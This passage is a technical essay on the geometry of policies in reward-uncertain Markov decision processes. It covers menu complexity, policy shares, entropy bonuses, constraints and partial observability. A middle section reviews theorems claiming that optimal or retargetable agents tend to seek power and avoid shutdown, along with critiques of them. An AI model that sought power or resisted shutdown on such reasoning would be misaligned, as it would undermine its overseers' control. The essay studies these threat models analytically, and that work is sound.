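| 4 | 10.2 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Individual problems with six and eight parameters varied a lot, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two attributes, the average rose only from 3.5 with 4 states to 11.3 with 64. These problems were random, and none of the averages came near the worst cases above. But even ordinary counts can be a practical obstacle. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that the full set is generally too large for their method to benefit from it.

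### Listing the selectable policies

A linear program can test in polynomial time whether a given policy is selectable. Listing all the vertices can take longer simply because there can be too many of them, so it is fairer to measure the running time relative to the length of the list.

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm takes a policy it has already found, changes one action, and uses a linear program to look for a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of policies found. But each new policy adds a constraint to the linear program, so later searches are slower.

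Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid this by moving from one normal cone to the next. For each policy, they compute the boundaries of the region of rewards where it is optimal, step across each boundary, solve the MDP there, and add the resulting policy to the list if it is new. Each policy has at most |S||A| boundaries, so the total time is proportional to the length of the list times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In their experiments this was faster by orders of magnitude. However, each step has a fixed minimum length, so the algorithm could skip a very thin region. Li and colleagues' search along the Pareto front likewise needs one round for each vertex of the front.

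A faster method exists for independent choices. *Convex Combinatorial Optimization* states that, for a fixed number of features k, all the vertices can be listed with a number of arithmetic operations proportional to n^(k−1). The number of vertices can grow at about the same rate.

### Choosing a menu

Even with a complete list of vertices, a planner who wants a short menu of first actions faces a hard problem. A menu is exact if its continuations reach every vertex. Checking whether a given menu is exact is coNP-complete. Yang proves that finding the shortest exact menu is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it harder still unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Here the choice is a menu, and the response is a path to a vertex that the menu may miss. Both results also hold if the planner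 tolerates a loss of any fixed size below 1, with weights between −1 and 1 and steps that each add at most one unit to one feature.

If steps have this form and the number of features is fixed, a menu is easy to check. After H steps, each feature's total is a whole number from 0 to H, so k features allow at most (H + 1)ᵏ combinations of totals, and a computer can go through them all. The superpolynomial shortest-path examples need costs with much finer gradations.

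Finding the shortest menu remains NP-complete for two or more features, even under these restrictions. Yang's proof uses set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Item i becomes the point 2m(i, i²), where m is the number of items. These points lie on a parabola, so they are all vertices. Each set becomes a first action that leads to the points for its items. An exact menu is then a collection of sets that covers every item. The construction has only m vertices, so the difficulty lies in covering them with few actions. With a single feature, two first actions are always enough, one leading to the lowest total and one to the highest.

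Yang also gives an algorithm whose running time is 2^(O(v)) times a polynomial in the size of the input, where v is the number of vertices:

1. Find some vertices by solving the planning problem for different weights, with a rule for breaking ties that always returns a vertex.
2. List the possible flat sides through the vertices found so far, and solve the planning problem in the direction perpendicular to each. If the result lies beyond the side, add it to the list and start this step again. Otherwise the list is complete.
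3. For each vertex, find weights that select it alone, and use them to check which first actions can reach it.
4. Go through all 2ᵛ sets of vertices to find the smallest menu that reaches every vertex.

The last step is easy with 20 vertices, which give about a million sets to consider, but infeasible with 1,024. For a fixed number of features, the number of possible sides in step 2 is only polynomial in v, so the exponential running time comes from choosing the menu.

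A planner who accepts small losses doesn't need the full list. Etessami and colleagues define an ε-approximate Pareto curve as a set of achievable points such that, for any achievable point, some point in the set is within a factor of 1 + ε of it, or better, on every objective. They prove that, for a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can find such a set in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε, even if the exact front has too many vertices to list. They work without discounting and credit Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) with the corresponding approximation for discounted rewards.

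## How often each policy is selected as the weights vary

A vertex can be optimal for a wide or very narrow range of weights. If we draw the weights at random, the probability of selecting a vertex is the probability that the weights fall in its normal cone. If every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero, we can ignore ties, and the probabilities, or shares, of the vertices add up to 1.

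Only the direction of the weights matters, so a simple choice is to draw a direction uniformly from the full circle. For the kite, each policy's share is then the angle of its cone divided by 360°. The cone of MM runs from the direction (3, 1) round to (−3, 1), an angle of 143.1°, so its share is 39.8%. The cone of SS is a right angle, so its share is 25.0%. SM and MS each have a cone of 63.4° and a share of 17.6%.

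The angle of a cone is 180° minus the angle of the polygon at that corner, so a random direction selects sharp corners more often. MM is at the top of the kite, where the angle is only 36.9°. SM and MS have equal shares because relabelling the two states swaps them. The relabelling turns x into 2 − x, which has the same effect as changing the sign of w₁, and that change leaves a uniform distribution of directions the same.

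The shares depend on how the weights are distributed. If the two weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, MM is selected 41.7% of the time, SS 25.0%, and SM and MS 16.7% each. If they are instead uniform between 0 and 1, MM is selected 83.3% of the time and SM 16.7%.

With many features the angles are hard to compute, but we can estimate the shares by drawing weights at random, solving the MDP for each draw and counting how often each policy is selected. This can miss vertices with small shares. In the earlier process with ten choices, two features and 1,024 vertices, each policy is optimal on an interval of λ of length 1/512. If λ is uniform between −1 and 1, each share is 1/1,024, and 1,024 random draws miss about 377 of the policies on average.

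### Recoding the features

If the designer counts moves in tens, the second feature becomes y/10. MM is then optimal when w₂ ≥ 10|w₁|/3, and SS when w₂ ≤ −10|w₁|. Both cones are much narrower than before. The table shows each policy's share of uniformly drawn weight directions under this and other codings.

| Features | SS | SM | MS | MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 25.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 39.8% |
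| x and y/10 | 3.2% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 9.3% |
| x and 10y | 46.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 48.9% |
| x + y and y | 32.4% | 8.3% | 14.8% | 44.6% |

The same four policies are at vertices in every row. An invertible recoding replaces the feature expectations μ with Bμ for some invertible matrix B. As with a shortened feature list, weights v on the new features act like weights Bᵀv on the old ones, but here Bᵀv can be any weight vector. The designer can therefore select exactly the same policies as before, with the same ties. But if the direction of v is uniform, the direction of Bᵀv usually isn't. For example, dividing y by ten has the same effect as keeping y and dividing its randomly drawn weight by ten. A policy's share therefore depends on both the features and the distribution of the weights.

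Recoding the features can bring the share of any vertex as close to one half as we like. We pick weights inside the vertex's cone and choose a recoding that maps almost every direction close to those weights or to their negatives. The share can never exceed one half, because opposite directions are equally likely and cannot both make the same vertex the only optimum.

We could avoid the choice of units by drawing an independent normal reward for each state-action pair, all with the same variance. The cone angles then come from the corners of the occupancy polytope, which is a flat kite in four-dimensional space. The shares are 29.6% for MM, 28.5% each for SM and MS, and 13.4% for SS, however we code x and y, though they depend on which states and actions the model distinguishes.

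### Counting over permutations

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study whether optimal agents tend to keep their options open when the rewards on states are random. They fix the starting state and describe each policy by its visit distribution, the discounted time it spends in each state. A visit distribution is non-dominated if, for some reward vector and discount factor, it has a higher return than every other visit distribution.

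At a fixed discount factor, the visit distributions that can be optimal in this way are the vertices of the feature polytope whose features are the times spent in each state. If the agent in the two-state example always starts in state 1, MM is dominated because, as shown earlier, no reward on states alone can select it. This holds at every positive discount factor. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a lemma that for every reward vector, at least one non-dominated option is optimal. In polytope terms, every optimal face contains a vertex.

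The probability that an action is optimal is the total probability of the cones of the vertices it can lead to, so it depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward vector with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. These permutations form the vector's orbit. They say that "most" rewards favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second.

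Let A and B be the sets of visit distributions available after going left and right. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every member of A into a member of B, so that B contains a copy of A. Take any rewards under which the best of A is strictly better than the best of B, and swap the rewards of the same states. The copy of A inside B is now worth what A was worth before, and A is worth no more than B was, so going right is strictly better. Different rewards stay different after the swap, so in every orbit at least as many members favour right as favour left.

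*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game. Going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. If the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, death is best in two of the six possible assignments and survival is best in four. The right has two copies of the single left-hand outcome, and the paper proves that with n such copies, the assignments favoring the right outnumber those favoring the left by at least n to 1.

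A result that holds in every orbit also holds for any distribution that gives all permutations of a reward vector the same probability. If ties have probability zero, n copies guarantee a share of at least n/(n + 1).

### Permuting the weights of features

Real rewards usually depend on observed features, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats, and most permutations of such a reward over individual states would be bizarre. Turner therefore repeated the count for linear rewards, permuting the feature weights instead of the state rewards.

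In his first gridworld, an agent that maximises its average reward per step can go left, where there are two terminal states, or right, where there are three. With a separate reward for each state, the right side contains only one whole copy of the left, so the theorem guarantees a share of at least 1/2 for going right. The actual share is 3/5 if the five rewards are all different, because the best state is on the right in 3/5 of permutations.

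Now suppose the features record only the shape in the agent's cell: triangle, circle or star. The left side offers a triangle or a blank cell, and the right side offers a circle, a star or a blank cell. Swapping triangle with either circle or star turns the left-hand options into right-hand ones, so the right side contains two copies of the left-hand options. This raises the right side's guaranteed share to 2/3, not counting ties. If the direction of the three weights is uniform, right is strictly better with probability 7/12 and left with probability 7/24. With the remaining probability of 1/8, all three weights are negative and the agent prefers a blank cell, which both sides offer.

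Other features give no guarantee. Suppose the features are the agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the achievable values are

left: (−1, 0) and (−1, −1)
right: (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Swapping the coordinates does not turn the left-hand set into part of the right-hand one, because weights of (−1, −1) make left optimal and the swap leaves them unchanged. Even without a guarantee, left is no more likely to be optimal than right, since with weights (a, b) right is better exactly when 2a + b > 0, which is true for half of all directions. This even split comes from reversing the signs of both weights, which is not a permutation. If the designer uses only positive weights, the agent always goes right.

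Features can also weaken a tendency. With a separate reward for each state, survival might be optimal a thousand times as often as death because it leads to many more states. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", the ratio falls to 1:1 because all the living states share one feature vector and count as a single option.

Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry of the environment to carry over to features: permuting the states and then computing the features must give the same result as computing the features and then permuting them. If P is the permutation of states, Q the permutation of features and F the matrix that converts visit distributions into feature expectations, the condition is FP = QF. When P maps every left-hand visit distribution d to a right-hand one, Q maps the feature expectations Fd to F(Pd), which are also achievable on the right. The shape features meet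 this condition for the relevant states. With the coordinates above as features, no permutation of the two features satisfies it.

How often a policy is selected also depends on which weights a designer might plausibly use. Turner considers the strategy game StarCraft II with a reward that weights the resources the agent holds at the end. Positive weights favour building up an economy. If all the weights are negative, an agent with the default starting resources can spend them on a unit or two and has little reason to do more. With a much larger starting stock, it might first cripple its opponent to spend without interference, so the sign of the weights does not always determine the agent's strategy.

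Permutation counts also depend on units. On the kite with non-negative weights (a, b), MM has a higher return than SM when b > a/3. Whenever (a, b) favours SM, (b, a) favours MM, so in every orbit at least as many weight vectors favour MM as favour SM. If the second feature is y/10 instead, SM has the higher return when a > 0.3b, and the comparison in every orbit is reversed. Swapping the weights treats one unit of each feature as interchangeable, so changing the units changes which policy "most" weights favour.

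### Do the shares predict real objectives?

In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post on the state-reward theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He added almost the same note to his analysis of features. He objects that the theorems treat the reward as the agent's goal and the trained policy as optimal. In practice, reward mainly provides updates to the network during training, and the resulting policy need not pursue reward. A later footnote in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* states this assumption and gives chess with a reward for winning as a case where it is roughly true.

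Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to counting permutations because the question is what will happen given the choices that human designers make, and designers do not pick permutations at random. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values favour one of the three harmful acts, but he argues that this is no reason to expect harm from an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation.

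Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage agents to seek power. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument, which the permutation count does not provide. The count shows that a random reward would be a bad choice under the theorem's conditions, but it does not measure how far a designer's choice is from random.

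Thorstad also changes the environment to test the argument. In the original version, the agent can enter one of two rooms or a single shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains copies of both rooms, so the same theorem now implies that most rewards favour going there. Designers have an easy way to make agents harmless if agents would in fact go to Dreamland. If agents would instead value all of Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

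Dreamland changes the count by splitting one state into many, much as counting moves in tens changes the shares on the kite. Using features can fix this. If one feature covers all of Dreamland and the reward there depends only on that feature, Dreamland's size no longer matters. But the designer or analyst then has to choose which states share a feature, and that choice can determine the result.

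In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals with random utilities and assumes that every permutation of a utility function is equally likely. If one choice gives access to every outcome that another does and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose it. This no longer follows if the larger set of outcomes contains a permuted copy of the smaller set rather than the smaller set itself.

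His counterexample has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is a copy of the upward option with the first two outcomes swapped, and an extra option, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so each direction still has a share of one half. The extra option doesn't increase the share for going down because the three options lie on a line with the copy in the middle, so the agent picks the extra option whenever it would otherwise have picked the copy.

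Tarsney also proves that some choices have no ranking that holds for all symmetric distributions. With three outcomes, suppose the first choice lets the agent rule out one outcome and face a fair coin toss between the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The expected utilities are:

| Utilities of the outcomes, in any order | First choice | Second choice |
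|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Every permutation of the first set of utilities favours the first choice, while every permutation of the second set favours the second. Independent normal utilities with the same mean and variance favour the first choice about 68% of the time, but a distribution with mostly bad outcomes and one good one would reverse the result. Symmetry alone therefore does not determine how often each choice is favoured. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. He expects that not knowing an agent's goals will hinder prediction less when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since nearly any goal then favours taking it.

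### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a list of feature weights, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each permutation of θ makes B more likely than A.
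2. The permuted parameters all belong to the allowed set.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points in the orbit.

Every parameter that favours A is then matched with n others that favour B, and no two of these groups overlap. So in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The second condition lets the analyst exclude implausible weights, but the argument fails if this removes the permuted weights on which it depends.

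Many imperfect agents meet these conditions. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that minimises utility also survives under four of the six permutations. A Boltzmann agent, which chooses outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, almost always survives under four. A satisficer chooses at random among outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it is more likely to survive than die under two permutations and equally likely to do either under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say in a caption that two thirds of permutations strictly favour survival for all these agents, but this is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because no permutation makes it more likely to die than survive.

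The procedure can also be an entire training process that takes the reward weights as input and produces the trained policy's behaviour as output. This partly answers Turner's own objection, since the policy no longer has to be optimal or have the reward as its goal. The argument then depends on whether changing the weights changes what the policy does.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end. The agent can get a key in the first room and a sword in the nearby rooms. They argue that if an agent stays in the first room for the key, swapping the two weights would make it leave for the sword, provided the training algorithm explores well enough to find the sword. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave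 the first room, so changing the weights cannot make it go for the sword.

The list of possible inventories also includes the sword and key together. When both weights are positive, the pair is always worth more than the key alone, so an optimal agent would leave without swapping. The four inventories (neither item, either one, or both) are the corners of a square, and each corner's cone covers a quarter of the circle of weight directions. If the weights can have either sign and their direction is uniformly distributed, an optimal agent needs to leave the room exactly half the time.

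*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the same theorem to study agents after training. Its conclusion is also about most members of each orbit, so the objections about designers and units still apply. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward weights would train different internal goals into a capable agent, which would make it retargetable through its reward. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs a separate, detailed argument.

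## When optimisation does not end at a vertex

So far the agent has maximised only a linear reward, known which state it is in, faced no limits on its behaviour, and had finitely many states and actions. If we change the objective, limit the agent's behaviour or restrict what it knows about the state, a randomised policy can be the only optimum. Even the policy that flips a coin in both states of the running example can be the only optimum, although no informative linear reward makes it optimal under the earlier assumptions.

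### An entropy bonus

Many learning algorithms reward the agent for randomising. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a bonus called the discounted causal entropy. It is the expected discounted total of −log π(a | s) over the actions the agent takes, or

H(π) = −Σ d(s, a) log π(a | s).

With natural logarithms, H is 0 for a deterministic policy and 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 for the policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability in both states. The agent now maximises w·μ(π) + H(π).

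To find the best policy, start with a single state in which action a is worth Q(a), including everything that follows. The agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)]. Let V = log Σ exp Q(a) and p(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), so that the numbers p(a) sum to 1. Substituting Q(a) = V + log p(a) gives

Σ π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)] = V − Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The last sum is the divergence of π from p, which is zero if π = p and positive otherwise. So the best probabilities are p(a), and the state is worth V. Applying this to every state gives

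V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the usual equations for optimal returns, with a smoother function in place of the maximum over actions. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the update from one V to the next is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the equations' only solution.

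An exponential is always positive, so the optimal policy has full support and its feature expectations are in the relative interior of the polytope. The table shows some optimal totals in the two-state example.

| Weights on x and y | Optimum with the bonus | Optimum without it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | every policy ties |
| (0, −1.10) | (1, 0.5) | SS at (1, 0) |
| (2.20, 0) | (1.25, 0.875) | SM at (1.5, 0.5) |
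| (10, 0) | (1.493, 0.513) | SM at (1.5, 0.5) |

The length of the weight vector now matters as well as its direction. As w₁ grows, the optimum approaches SM but never reaches it. Some algorithms multiply the bonus by a constant, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing the weights by that constant.

### Weights for every interior point

Suppose we know the feature expectations μ* of some observed behaviour and want weights that reproduce them. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) introduced a general rule for such problems, which is to choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match μ*. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) justifies this choice by showing that it minimises the worst-case prediction log-loss over all behaviour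 that matches μ*.

With the occupancy measure d as the unknown, the problem is to maximise H(d) subject to μ(d) = μ* and the flow equations. To derive the dual problem, we give each matching condition a weight and form the Lagrangian

L(d, w) = H(d) + w·(μ(d) − μ*).

For fixed w, the last part, −w·μ*, is a constant. Maximising L over d is therefore the entropy-bonus problem we have just solved, and the maximum is

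g(w) = Σ p₀(s)V(s) − w·μ*.

If d matches μ*, then L(d, w) = H(d), so g(w) is at least as high as the entropy of every matching policy. The dual problem is to choose w to make this upper bound as low as possible. The function g is a maximum of linear functions of w, so it is convex, and its gradient is

∇g(w) = μ(π_w) − μ*,

where π_w is the optimal policy for w. Gradient descent lowers the weight on a feature if the current policy collects too much of it and raises the weight if it collects too little. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so π_w matches μ*. Its entropy then equals the upper bound, so no other matching policy has more.

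The function g has a minimum if μ* is in the relative interior of the polytope. Entropy is never negative, so g(w) is at least the highest value of w·(μ(d) − μ*) over the polytope. For non-trivial w this value is positive, because no such weights make μ* optimal, and it doubles when w doubles. Adding trivial weights to w doesn't change g. So g rises without limit in every non-trivial direction and therefore has a minimum.

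The solution is unique up to trivial weights. Entropy is strictly concave on the occupancy polytope, because mixing two different measures averages unequal action probabilities in some state. Only one policy π can therefore have the highest entropy among those that match μ*. If w and w′ both produce π, each satisfies

w·φ(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

with its own V. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a shaping term, whose total is the same under every policy, so w − w′ is trivial.

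Gleave and Toyer describe the matching problem as non-convex in general. That is true if the unknowns are the action probabilities, because feature expectations are not linear in them. If the unknown is instead the occupancy measure, the objective is concave and the constraints are linear.

If μ* is on the boundary, no finite weights match it. To reproduce SM exactly, a learner would have to increase its weights without limit. Ziebart and colleagues assume full support for this reason, and note that the problem disappears if the learner only has to match the totals to within a small error.

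They also observe that usually no optimal policy has the demonstrated feature totals, while many randomised policies do. They compared two methods on a simulated helicopter that had to hover, using five 100-step demonstrations from an optimal controller with noise added to its actions. A maximum-margin method, which looks for costs under which the demonstrations score best, learned poor controllers because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The maximum-entropy policy matched the demonstrations' expected cost by design.

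The researchers then computed the optimal controller for the learned costs without an entropy bonus. It did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, which they say is guaranteed because the costs were quadratic. A finite MDP has no such guarantee. In the two-state example, the learner infers the weights (0, −1.10) from a demonstrator at (1, 0.5), and an agent that optimises these weights without the bonus follows SS. If the true reward is 1 for each move, the return falls from 0.5 to 0.

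The choice of entropy matters when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, including the states, encourages actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Unlike causal entropy, trajectory entropy includes a term for the randomness of the transitions. This term is linear in the occupancy measure, so it acts like a reward for unpredictable transitions.

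### Concave objectives

Entropy is one of many objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study the general case in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They minimise convex functions, which is equivalent to maximising concave ones, and their examples include exploration and learning from demonstrations.

Let f be a smooth concave function of the feature expectations, let μ* be its maximiser over the polytope, and let w* be the gradient of f at μ*. A small step from μ* towards any other achievable point μ cannot increase f, so

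w*·(μ − μ*) ≤ 0 for every achievable μ.

μ* is therefore optimal for the linear reward with weights w*. Unless μ* is a vertex, other points are optimal too, and if μ* is in the relative interior, w* gives every policy the same value.

For example, suppose the designer wants both time in state 1 and moves, with diminishing returns from each, and chooses f = 2 log x + log y. On the edge from SM to MM, y = 5 − 3x, and f is highest at x = 10/9 and y = 5/3. The agent reaches this point by moving with probability 0.7 in state 1 and always moving in state 2. The gradient there is (2/x, 1/y) = (1.8, 0.6), which is parallel to (3, 1). With the gradient as fixed reward weights, SM, MM and the target all earn 3. An agent that maximises this reward may therefore follow SM, where f is 0.12, or MM, where it is 0.69, instead of the target, where it is 0.72.

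Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective. This is because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some objectives, such as entropy, have no optimal policy that is deterministic. So even the best dual weights are not enough to recover the target policy.

Their solution is to change the reward as the agent learns. In one version, known as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, each round works as follows:

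1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies found so far.
2. Use the gradient of f at this average as the reward.
3. Find an optimal policy for that reward and add it to the collection.

If the algorithm starts with SM in the example above, it selects MM for the next four rounds and then SM again. It selects MM whenever MM makes up less than 7/9 of the collection, so the average approaches the target. The algorithm doesn't need to find a randomised policy in any round. To act on the result, the agent can pick a policy from the collection at random before it starts, or convert the average occupancy measure into one policy.

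Zahavy and colleagues point out that one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms for learning from demonstrations has this form. It minimises the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, so the reward weights in each round are those expectations minus the current average policy's. Once the two match, the weights are all zero. The last round's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the expert wants, even though the average policy is right.

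Maximising a convex function, by contrast, leads to vertices. Zahavy and colleagues note that some skill-learning methods maximise the same divergence that a popular imitation method minimises. This agrees with Eysenbach and colleagues' finding that the learned skills all lie at vertices.

### Constraints

A designer can also limit the expected total of some quantity, such as energy use or the number of moves. Zahavy and colleagues cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) among the works on problems in which the reward and the limits are both linear. The achievable occupancy measures that satisfy these limits still form a polytope, and a linear reward is still maximised at one of its vertices. But some of these vertices are new, and their policies may randomise.

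The earlier count of zeros also bounds the amount of randomisation. If every policy visits every state, each of the m added constraints can replace one zero entry at a vertex, so at most |S| + m entries are positive. Each state has at least one positive entry, so the policy uses at most m actions beyond one per state. With a single constraint, it randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

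In the two-state example, let the weights be (1, 1), so that MM is optimal with a return of 3, and allow at most one discounted move on average (y ≤ 1). The limit cuts off the top of the kite and creates new vertices at (2/3, 1) and (4/3, 1). The second one has a return of 7/3, while SM earns only 2, so it is the unique optimum. It is two thirds SM and one third MM:

| Pair | SM | MM | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
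| (1, stay) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, move) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| (2, stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, move) | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

Dividing by the state totals gives a policy that moves with probability 1/4 in state 1 and always moves in state 2. It has three positive entries, one more than the number of states, which is within the bound.

The designer could replace the limit with a penalty per move. A penalty of 2/3 changes the weights to (1, 1/3), under which SM, MM and the new vertex tie. Any lower penalty makes MM the only optimum, which exceeds the limit, and a slightly higher one makes SM the only optimum, which leaves half of the allowance unused. No fixed penalty makes the agent prefer the constrained optimum to both SM and MM.

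A second constraint can make the coin-flipping policy uniquely optimal. If the designer requires x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, the highest value of x + y is 2, and only the policy that flips a coin in both states attains it. This policy randomises in two states, so it reaches the bound for two constraints.

### Agents that cannot see the state

A memoryless policy that depends on an incomplete observation must use the same action probabilities in all states that give the same observation. Mixing two such policies can break this rule, because the two may spend different amounts of time in those states.

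Suppose the agent in the two-state example always starts in state 1 and cannot tell the states apart. Its only choice is the probability p of moving. This gives

x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2p) and y = 2p,

which is a curve from (2, 0), where the agent always stays, to (4/3, 2), where it always moves. The midpoint of the straight line between these ends is (5/3, 1), which is not on the curve. To reach it without a coin flip before the start, the agent would have to stay with probability 0.6 in state 1 and always move in state 2.

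With weights (−4, −1), which penalise time in state 1 and also moves, the returns are:

| Policy | Totals (x, y) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (2, 0) | −8 |
| Always move | (4/3, 2) | −7.33 |
| Flip a coin at every step | (1.5, 1) | −7 |
| Move once, then stay | (1, 1) | −5 |

The first three policies are memoryless, and p = 1/2 is the unique optimum for an agent without memory. Randomising once before the start doesn't help, because any weighted average of −8 and −7.33 is below −7. Memory does help, because an agent that remembers whether it has already moved can leave state 1 and stop, and this policy is deterministic.

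*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) shows that the set of achievable measures generally isn't convex but splits into convex pieces. A linear reward has its maximum at an extreme point of one of these pieces. The paper uses this to bound how much an optimal memoryless policy needs to randomise. If u of the observations can come from more than one state, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most u(|A| − 1) actions in total beyond one per observation. In the example, u = 1 and |A| = 2, so the bound is one extra action, which the coin-flipping policy uses.

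One example has n actions and n states that all look the same to the agent. The action that matches the state earns 1 and moves the agent to a random state. Any other action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck. The best memoryless policy chooses all n actions with equal probability, for an average reward of 2/n − 1 per step.

Montúfar and colleagues also searched smaller families of policies in a maze with four actions and 10 observations, two of them ambiguous. The full set of policies has 30 dimensions, but a 23-dimensional family learned better on average over five runs. Only the 30-dimensional family meets their sufficient condition for including an optimal policy here, so the result for the smaller family is empirical.

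Dressler and colleagues describe the curved set with equations for the case where each state always produces the same observation. For two states that look alike, the occupancy measure must satisfy

d(1, stay) × d(2, move) = d(1, move) × d(2, stay),

which says that the agent divides its time between the two actions in the same proportions in both states. The equation is quadratic, so linear programming no longer applies. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, and a search that makes only small improvements can stop at a policy that is best among its neighbours but not overall.

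### Infinitely many states or actions

With infinitely many states or actions, the set of achievable totals may have curved sides, like the stadium shape mentioned earlier. A point is extreme if it is not a mixture of other points in the set, and exposed if it is the only maximiser of some linear function. A set with curved sides can have extreme points that are not exposed.

Suppose an agent chooses one number t between −1 and 1. The first feature is t, and the second is t² if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The choice t = 0 gives (0, 0), an extreme point, but it is optimal only for positive multiples of the weights (0, −1), for which every negative t is also optimal. With weights (a, −1), the optimal choice is −1 if a is slightly negative and a/2 if a is slightly positive. So t = 0 is optimal only when tied with other choices, even though it is a deterministic choice at an extreme point.

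If the agent could choose t only from multiples of a small step δ, the weights (a, −1) would make t = 0 the only optimal choice whenever 0 < a < δ. This range of weights shrinks to nothing as δ approaches 0.

*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, from December 2025, studies processes that eventually reach a set of states where they stay and earn no further reward. The expected time to reach this set must be finite under every policy. Discounted processes fit this description if we replace discounting with a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step.

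The paper defines a face as a convex subset whose points are not mixtures of points outside it. By this definition, t = 0 is a face by itself, even though it is not the full set of maximisers for any reward. The smallest face containing an occupancy measure d consists of the measures that are nowhere more than some fixed multiple of d. In a finite process, these are the measures that use only state-action pairs that d uses. With infinitely many pairs, the condition is stricter, because the ratio between two measures can be unbounded even if they use the same pairs.

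The main result applies to "uniformly absorbing" processes, in which the expected time left after n steps shrinks to zero at a rate that holds for all policies. Discounted processes qualify because the expected time left is γⁿ/(1−γ) under every policy. In a uniformly absorbing process with k features, the agent can match the feature expectations of any policy, including one with memory, by choosing at random among at most k + 1 deterministic policies before it starts. For finite MDPs the result follows from a standard theorem about polytopes, but the paper describes the general version as new even for a single feature.

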